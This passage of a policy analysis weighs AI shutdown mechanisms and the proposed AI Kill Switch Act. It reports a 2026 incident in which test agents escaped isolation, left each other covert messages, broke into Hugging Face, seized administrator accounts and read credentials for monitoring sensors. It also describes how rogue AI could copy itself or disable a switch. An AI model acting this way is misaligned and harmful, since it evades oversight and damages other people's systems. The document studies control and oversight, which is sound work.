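- Disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
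- Physically disconnect the network. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

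The remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up the computing power the system needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find copies and delete them. A hunter could have the use of whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to take whatever machines it could find. But the hunter might need so much independence to compete that people could lose control of it as well. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative.

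Vermeer's assessment is preliminary, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. It is good evidence that no quick global off switch exists today, but weaker evidence that many local shutdowns, planned jointly by governments and companies, would fail. Vermeer thinks such planning could open up better options, and that the lack of a reliable remedy makes prevention more important. Plans would also have to address whom to act against. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants had to advise a US president during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need.

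Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". He recommends investing immediately in resilience for the impossible ones, to limit what an AI could attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, puts more weight on being able to stop AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down unsafe systems and projects, and argues that governments should start building it before they need it.

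## The view that shutdown must be built in and required by law

People who want a legal duty accept the main points of both earlier views, that operators can usually stop a deployment that stays within known accounts and that nobody can count on stopping one that has spread. They conclude that governments should make companies prepare before deployment, while the company still controls every copy. Perez, ControlAI and MIRI argue for some version of this, and politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London have put forward proposals. The most detailed proposal is a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

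### Why early, and why by law

Much of what a fast shutdown requires has to be in place beforehand. In the earlier estimate, setting up permissions in advance cut the shutdown time from almost 25 hours to 55 minutes. Responders also can't improvise logs the agent can't alter, agreements with the clouds that host the model, or backup systems for customers who depend on it. An agent that is already misbehaving may interfere with engineers who try to add a shutdown switch.

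Other industries build shutdown mechanisms in from the start. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety instrumented systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The comparison is a good argument for early design, but it is little evidence of how well a switch for AI would work, because a refinery stays in one place and does not try to keep running.

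The argument for a legal duty is that a company pays the whole cost of preparing for a shutdown, while much of the harm from a runaway system falls on other people. Suppose preparation costs $20 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, which prevents $100 million of expected damage a year. A company that would end up paying for only a tenth of the damage would spend $20 million to save itself $10 million. With these invented figures, it would prepare voluntarily only if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the damage.

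Developers may have a commercial reason to build good shutdown switches without a law. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, says in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and win customers from those who can't. This incentive probably covers the failures that customers worry about, since customers can ask for a switch in their contracts. The case for a legal duty is strongest where an escaped agent attacks other people's systems, because those people have no contract with the developer.

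### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers and what it requires

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- The company operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
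- It makes the system available to third parties, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

If an hour on an accelerator costs $2, then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 5,700 accelerators running for a year. Few companies would meet the revenue condition. A partner at the law firm Reed Smith told TechTarget that this should reassure businesses that only use AI. But the condition may exclude systems that the sponsors want to cover. On a literal reading, the bill would not apply to a new model until its second year at the earliest, because the model would have earned nothing the year before its release. The bill might apply sooner if "technology" means a company's whole line of models rather than one model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle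 this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to answer requests;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky;
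- shut the system down.

DHS would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider milder measures as well, such as throttling the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

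The bill does not define "shut down" or set a time limit for it. It also does not require drills, so a company might first test its switch in an emergency. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for carrying out a shutdown, but these would be voluntary and could appear three months after the binding rules.

### Triggers, appeals and penalties

DHS could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but it would not need their agreement. Any of the following counts as a covered incident if it happens outside testing:

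- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

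Three of the four triggers require no damage, so DHS could step in early, but it could not issue an order just because an incident looked likely. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another supporter, says the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses similar words about the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, but not about the power to issue orders.

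A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, though DHS could act sooner if it heard of the incident some other way. The model in Palisade's experiment made a chain of three copies in under three hours.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. A company that receives one must preserve the weights and monitoring data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must check the company's compliance through an audit, monitoring data, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. This is better than accepting the company's word, and it corresponds to the "verify" step of a shutdown.

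A company that objects has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force while DHS decides. If DHS does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Requiring the company to comply before its objection is resolved makes sense when copies may be spreading, but it also increases the harm from a mistaken or abusive order.

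DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. At the maximum, the lower fine would total $730 million over a year, more than the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill. A fine that large would easily make preparation worthwhile in the invented example above. The higher fine may be too small to deter the biggest companies. A company that earns $36.5 billion a year from a system takes in $100 million a day, five times the maximum fine for leaving it running. DHS could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order.

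Technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them are also exempt. This encourages companies to look for faults, since they can repair a switch that fails in a test without paying a fine. But there is no exception for emergencies, so a company whose switch failed during a real incident might escape a fine by repairing it within 30 days.

### The bill in cases A, B and C

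The bill best fits case A, where every replica is in an account the operator knows about. Large operators can already stop inference and cut off users, so the bill would mainly add a government power to order a stop and a duty to prove it happened. It would help most if an operator could stop a system but did not want to.

In case B, an order binds only the covered company. If an agent has opened an account with a small cloud provider or broken into a hospital's server, DHS could investigate and demand documents or testimony, but the bill would not let it order the provider or the hospital to shut anything down. The developer would have to ask them for help, or the government would have to use other laws. The bill does not require companies to keep a list of where their systems run.

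The bill helps least in case C. A thief who runs stolen weights will not comply with a DHS rule, and most people who run a published model earn far less than $500 million from it. The bill also exempts people who operate or share a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. When DHS updates the definitions, it must consider how companies make their weights available, so it could bring more developers of open-weight models under the rules. Those developers' switches would still not shut down copies that others had already downloaded.

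Copies held by another company are a separate problem, even when their location is known. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, so the bill would cover Amazon directly if it earned enough from Claude. A host that earned less than the threshold would have no duties, and Anthropic would need its cooperation. Even a large host might dispute its duties. The bill requires each company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity", and a host could argue that the model belongs to its developer. DHS could send a separate order to each covered company, but the bill has no procedure for making them act at the same time.

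The mid-sized firm in the example by Colgan and colleagues would probably fall below the revenue threshold. The bill might well cover the developer that licensed the model to the firm, but that developer could not switch off the retrained agent. It is unclear whether the developer's duty to be able to shut down its system extends to the retrained copy. If it does, developers would have to include a shutdown right and a working shutdown mechanism with every such licence, or stop giving customers the weights.

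### The two events behind the bill

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems raised by two events in the summer of 2026: the OpenAI breach and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the Commerce Department's order. Neither event clearly fits the bill's definitions.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill is a poor fit for the OpenAI breach, which began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only companies that offer the system to third parties. The sponsors' copy is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the poor fit.

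DHS could reasonably respond that an agent that has broken into another company is no longer being red-teamed. The bill defines red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, and the agent has left that environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The exclusion is sensible, because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown and would otherwise have to report each success. Congress could fix the problem by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment and by covering unreleased models.

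Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the government acted in Anthropic's case after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", but DHS might not have been able to use the AI Kill Switch Act on the same facts, because a dangerous capability behind a weak safeguard is not by itself a covered incident under the Act.

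### Other proposals and where they stand

| Proposal | What it says about shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Large companies must be able to shut systems down; DHS can order it | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senator Kennedy; probably S. 5417) | AI systems must have a kill switch | Blocked on the Senate floor in September |
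| AI Emergency Button Act (Representative Kean) | Developers must install an emergency kill switch | Introduced on 24 September |
| California executive order N-9-26 | Experts and state agencies must study how to ensure shutdown | Issued in September; led to the November plan |
| California's November plan | Companies must have verified shutdown protocols; the state can order an immediate shutdown | Recommendations awaiting legislation |
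| Lord Clement-Jones's amendment (UK) | The government could shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres | Rejected by the government in September |

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not, the bill lapses and someone must reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats, who will have the majority, have elected him chair of their caucus.

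Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single objection can stop, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, reports that Senator Rand Paul objected and called for a better understanding of AI regulation first. The bill did not get a full vote, so the result is little evidence of how many senators support it. A week later Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

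California considered a shutdown duty well before Congress did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes the industry's protests during the legislative debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea in an executive order two years later, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. The order convened a group of experts and asked them how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models can be stopped, but it did not give the state the power to shut anything down.

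The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out a plan, released on 18 November, that would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In these respects the plan is more demanding than H.R. 9917, which does not provide for routine checks of the shutdown switch before an emergency and barely covers models still in development. But the plan is only a set of recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

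Congress could still restrict what California can require. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would as introduced stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Emergency shutdown is not on that list, but verifying shutdown protocols might count as an outside audit. On 19 November, one of the sponsors released a summary of the bill under which states could instead keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast notes that no bill text matching the summary has followed.

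In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed emergency powers in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that these included shutting down data centres in response to a national security threat. The government rejected the proposal within days. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". According to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), the government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere.

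This is a good objection to a power that only blocks British users. It is weaker against a power over data centres, because British law covers replicas running in Britain wherever their developer is based. Those replicas may also be part of an attack on someone else. Closing a British site would not end a worldwide incident, but a worldwide shutdown is possible only if each site can be closed by some country.

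The government later tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the new clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Those powers could help officials detect a problem, but they do not replace the power to order a shutdown, which Clement-Jones wanted.

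### From an order to a working switch

Colgan and colleagues criticise proposals of this kind for settling who decides on a shutdown but not how to carry it out. That leaves much to settle, because each level described in the CSET briefing by Feldgoise and colleagues has its own owners and a range of possible actions, from narrow to broad. For example, a network carrier could block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

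Different incidents call for different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block an internet address, close an account or block the program that connects the model to its tools. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, responders may need several broader switches at once, with different owners who have to coordinate. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever issues an order should be able to answer these questions:

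1. Where is the incident coming from?
2. Which switch, or combination of switches, would stop it with the least disruption?
3. Who controls those switches, and how can officials contact them?
4. How will anyone check that the stop worked?

H.R. 9917 best addresses the last question, because DHS has to verify compliance. Its requirement that orders be proportionate helps with the second, but only for switches that covered companies control. DHS could address the first by using subpoenas and investigations to trace an incident, though these might take too long in an emergency. The bill does not require a list of who owns the other switches or how to contact them. So the criticism by Colgan and colleagues is largely fair for case B, where this information is most needed, but less fair for case A, where the company receiving the order also controls the machines or has a contract with whoever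 does.

DW observes that the bill would still rely on private companies to cooperate, and Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. A duty to maintain a switch is therefore much more useful if someone tests the switch against a system trying to evade it.

Lieu and Moran do not address the point about carrying out an order in their press release, but their bill gives CISA discretion that could partly answer it. The agency could write rules requiring inventories, emergency contacts at every host and regular tests as part of maintaining a shutdown capability. It might also use its power to update the definition of a covered company to include smaller hosts, although a court could find that this went further than Congress intended. Network carriers and electricity utilities would be harder to include, since they do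 not operate AI systems or offer them to customers.

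## The view that a mandated kill switch does more harm than good

Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act want Congress to reject it partly because of the discretion it gives CISA, although that discretion might let the agency repair the Act. An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that the agency would have far too much freedom to decide what counts as a risk. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Ibrahim's (2026) article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, predicts that the bill would slow innovation and harm competition and security.

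Opponents of a mandated kill switch argue that officials could use it for political ends, an attacker could take it over, it could go off by accident, and it could cut off services that hospitals, banks or security teams need.

### Political use

A government that can switch off a product can pressure the company that sells it. A company that earns $100 million a day from an AI system would lose $1.8 billion in revenue in an 18-day shutdown, so an official might get concessions just by hinting at one.

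The US order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the company withdrew both models within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The company said the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

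*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the order. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, a federal judge had found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

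None of this proves that the order was political. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards, as one would expect if the concern was genuine. The clearer problem is that the government could take two leading models away from everyone without publishing its evidence or the standard it had applied. Outsiders therefore had little means of telling whether a grudge or a security concern was behind the decision.

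### The "internet kill switch" debate of 2010

Congress had a similar argument over the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which Senator Joe Lieberman introduced in June 2010. The bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on companies that ran critical networks. Critics called this an "internet kill switch", and Lieberman's own comments made the name more credible. IVN's *Internet kill switch would pose a clear and present danger* (2010) quotes him as saying that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that "we need to have that here too". The Washington Times (2010) reported that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, then endorsed a presidential power to shut down the entire internet.

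Two dozen civil liberties and privacy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the bill's sponsors asking for stronger protection of free speech and privacy. Businesses objected to the limits on appeals. Under the draft, a company could appeal an emergency order to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the courts could not intervene, according to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'*.

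In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet during mass protests. *Not Like an Egyptian*, an article in the Texas Law Review, cites two explanations of how it did so: someone threw a breaker at a major exchange point, or officials told internet providers one by one to disconnect. The American sponsors insisted that their bill was different and brought back a version stating that no official could shut down the internet, but neither version became law.

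The first version lapsed when that Congress ended, so public distrust was not the only cause. But opponents could point to Egypt as an example of what they feared, and the ban on court review gave them a concrete reason to doubt the sponsors' promises of restraint. H.R. 9917 avoids that mistake by letting companies go to court.

In 2010, Lieberman and the other sponsors said the president already had broader powers under the Communications Act of 1934, so a new law would constrain how he used them. Lieu now says much the same about the order against Anthropic, complaining that Washington had no defined risk thresholds or graduated options. This is a good reply if the new law replaces the older power, but an administration that dislikes the new procedure can go around it if export controls stay available for the same purpose.

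### An attacker at the switch

CyberScoop's article calls a mandated switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and attackers then try to exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later.

Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories discovered a flaw in the Clipper chip that let people use its encryption while defeating the government's access. The flaw did not let strangers read other people's messages. Clipper therefore shows that users can evade a mandated control, which supports the fear of theft less than it supports Ibrahim's claim that the bill won't stop a rogue AI.

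A closer case is the attack on Viasat, a satellite internet company, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Viasat reported that intruders entered the network it used to manage customers' modems, then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote part of the modems' memory and knocked tens of thousands of them offline across Europe. A German wind turbine maker lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines. The modems were built to accept commands from whoever controlled the management network, so the attackers did not need to break into each one separately.

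An attacker could also trick the switch's owner into using it, perhaps with forged logs that might make a system that is working normally look as if it were escaping. Under H.R. 9917, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction is itself grounds for an emergency order, so a hostile state could try to create those grounds to get an American company's main product shut down.

How much the mandate would add to these risks depends on its design. Under H.R. 9917, the government would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, and DHS would not get a remote control. Large AI companies already have administrative accounts that a thief could use to stop their services. The danger would grow if CISA's rules led companies to combine many separate controls into one fast switch, because an intruder would then need to break into only one system. An international switch, such as the one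 ControlAI proposes, would be an even more valuable target.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known case of one central channel disabling machines worldwide was an accident. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that made the software look for a twenty-first input when only twenty existed. As a result, the software read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

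CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of the total. Machines stuck in the loop could not reliably download the correction, so technicians often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike said that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99 per cent after ten. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

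A mistaken AI shutdown would probably be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike outage. Halting a replica does not damage the machine it runs on, and the operator can restart it from the control plane, so recovery might take hours. CrowdStrike built its update channel for commercial reasons, without any law requiring it. The case shows how fast a trusted channel can spread a mistake, but it provides little evidence of how often a mandated switch would be triggered wrongly.

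In the invented example used earlier to justify a legal duty, preparation brought a net gain of $80 million a year. If a false shutdown cost as much as the CrowdStrike failure, the mandate would do more harm than good if it caused more than about one false shutdown every 68 years. If the accident it guards against cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the mandate would still pay for itself with a false shutdown every seven months. Much of the disagreement over kill switches is therefore about how bad a runaway AI could be.

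### Services that people depend on

A correct decision to shut down a system can still hurt people who rely on it. The CrowdStrike failure gives some idea of how a shutdown could affect hospitals. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. The failure affected some services that staff use directly to care for patients, such as access to health records.

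The order against Anthropic is the best AI example for this view. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says customers had no warning or transition period. Those customers included the security teams whose leaders objected to losing their tools. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings behind the order and thought the testers had only asked the model what "normal defenders" would ask. The order was a mild test of customers' dependence on AI, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. CyberScoop's article predicts that agents will become embedded in banking, power grids and water systems, where a sudden stop could do much more damage.

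Dependence on an AI system also makes a switch harder to use when it is needed. An official who expects a shutdown to close hospitals may wait for more evidence while a dangerous agent spreads. But a company deciding on its own whether to shut the system down would have the same reason to wait, so this argument supports having backups much more strongly than it supports having no switch.

Advisers are telling businesses to prepare for a shutdown whether or not Congress passes a law. McEachran says organisations must have a plan for one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls might keep serving its American users under an order like the one in June. Judging by that order,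 a customer's plan should assume no notice and an outage of two or three weeks. An older model from the same developer would have been an adequate backup in June, but it would be useless if an order covered everything the developer ran.

### Safeguards on the use of a switch

Supporters of a mandate reply that the law can restrict how anyone uses the switch. The five most obvious restrictions each help with some of the dangers more than others.

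| Safeguard | Political use | Attack | Accident | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow actions before broad ones | Limits the damage | Little help if the attacker can skip steps | Limits the damage | Helps most |
| Two-party authorisation | Helps only if the parties are independent | Helps most | Helps against human error | No help |
| Court review | Helps most, if it is quick | Little help | Helps after the event | Little help |
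| Time limits | Prevent indefinite shutdowns | Little help | Force a second look | Shorten the outage |
| Published use | Exposes selective orders | No help | Helps others learn | No help |

In a graduated response, officials or engineers block an account or one capability before they stop a whole model. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the bill this way. A graduated response works only if the company has already built the narrow controls. Anthropic had no control that could bar only foreign nationals, which is why the June order became a worldwide shutdown. Starting gradually also limits accidents. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, and waited, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. There may not be time to start gradually if an agent is copying itself.

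Two-party authorisation prevents any one person from triggering the switch alone, and it need not slow a shutdown if there is a spare keyholder. Suppose each keyholder has a 95 per cent chance of being reachable in time and a 1 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control. Requiring both of two keys cuts the risk of misuse to 1 in 10,000, but responders could then act in time only about 90 per cent of the time. Requiring any two of three keys lets them act in time more than 99 per cent of the time, with a risk of misuse of about 3 in 10,000.

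These figures hold only if the keyholders fail independently, which they might not in cases of political abuse. The president can fire at will both the DHS secretary and the officials whom DHS must consult under H.R. 9917, so even requiring those officials' agreement would be a weak check. Requiring agreement from a judge or an independent technical body would protect better against a president with a grudge, but would probably take longer.

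Court review may also come too late, because an order under H.R. 9917 could do most of its damage before a court ruled. Congress could instead make each order expire unless a judge confirmed it. A temporary restraining order that an American court grants without hearing the other side already expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. A 14-day limit would have ended the order against Anthropic only four days early, while a three-day limit would have ended it on 15 June unless the government had persuaded a judge to confirm it. But a deadline is dangerous if the threat is real and the evidence is slow to gather, because the company could restart the system once the order expired. A judge could reduce this risk by allowing a short extension.

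Publication worked fairly well in June, when Anthropic announced the order on the day it arrived and lawyers and security experts were disputing it within days. A law could also require the government to publish its reasons, but let it delay publishing technical details that would help others repeat a jailbreak.

Together these safeguards answer much of the objection about political use, if someone outside the administration must approve an order or can quickly overturn it. They also make accidents smaller and shorter. They protect much less against an intruder who controls the company's own systems, because the intruder would ignore the legal procedure, and they cannot keep a hospital running when its software stops.

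### Standards and liability instead of a switch

CyberScoop's article proposes that Congress wait until the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation finishes its security standards for agents, and then require red-teaming, stronger security and clear liability. Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, takes a similar approach. McEachran reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and best practices for controlling agents.

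Liability is the most promising of these alternatives because it addresses the main economic argument for a mandate, which is that much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A company that expected to pay for all the damage its system caused would have good reason to prepare without being told to. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and victims would have to prove which system had harmed them. Liability also gives nobody the authority to step in if the company hesitates while its agent is still running.

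## How fast operators notice and act: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Vermeer's confidence in existing controls assumes that an operator with full authority over a misbehaving deployment would notice the problem and stop it in time. People who doubt that a spreading system can be stopped expect it to move faster than its operator.

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test itself and no customers depended on it, so the company could have stopped the agents without asking anyone. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the times of many of the events to the minute, which makes it possible to measure how quickly the company responded.

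### A timeline of decisions

Most of the agents involved were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. They fetched software from an internal server running a program called Artifactory, and agents also used it, without permission, to leave each other messages.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | One team noticed both |
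| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the server the night before | Found a break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Began new test runs | Resumed cyber evaluations on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | No response reported |
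| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Made unusual requests to identity services | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Had administrator control of a research cluster | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | | Removed 22 administrator accounts and six running units (pods), disabled 311 message repositories and blocked ExploitGym |
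| 23 July | | Reported the main model's family shut down and its weights locked |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | | Found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the family |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff let the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the activity may have seemed close to normal.

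The responders who investigated an outage on 5 July acted faster. They took the server offline the same day and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16 the next morning. But they treated the incident mainly as a server fault. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling it did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May.

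The rebuild erased the messages, but the main model retained what it had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. Its agents set up a new board on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed.

### The delay at each step

These times can be matched to the seven steps of a shutdown. The steps overlapped, so the delays should not be added together.

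| Step | Period measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Renewed internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
| Decide | Alert to the first stops | At most 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Find | First stops to discovery of the last checkpoint | 9 to 10 days |
| Reach | No separate time published | Some of the 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Stop | First stops to a full block on new ExploitGym runs | Up to 30 hours |
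| Verify | Model family reported shut down to discovery of the last checkpoint | About 6 days |
| Keep stopped | Server takedown on 5 July to the restart on 7 July | The first stop lasted about 2 days |

Detection and finding were by far the slowest steps. About three weeks passed from the agents' return to the internet until the last checkpoint went down. Detection took more than half of that time, and the decision on 19 July took about 1 per cent.

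If 27 June is instead counted as the moment of detection, then detection was fairly quick and the decision to shut down was slow. The monitoring tool raised that day's alert within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access to the server, but OpenAI did not begin its lasting shutdown until 22 days later. Both counts are reasonable, because the tools missed the renewed activity in July, but people had already seen enough in June to justify a stop.

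The earlier estimate of a 55-minute shutdown allowed 10 minutes for detection and 30 for the decision. OpenAI's actual delays were so much longer that the few minutes a cloud takes to apply a permission change hardly mattered.

The agents also did a lot of damage in those five and a half hours. By 14:43 on 19 July they had begun reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. They took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted about eight hours later. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come before all of this. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to blind its monitoring. If they had, one theft could have weakened both detection and verification, the kind of linked failure Colgan and colleagues warn about.

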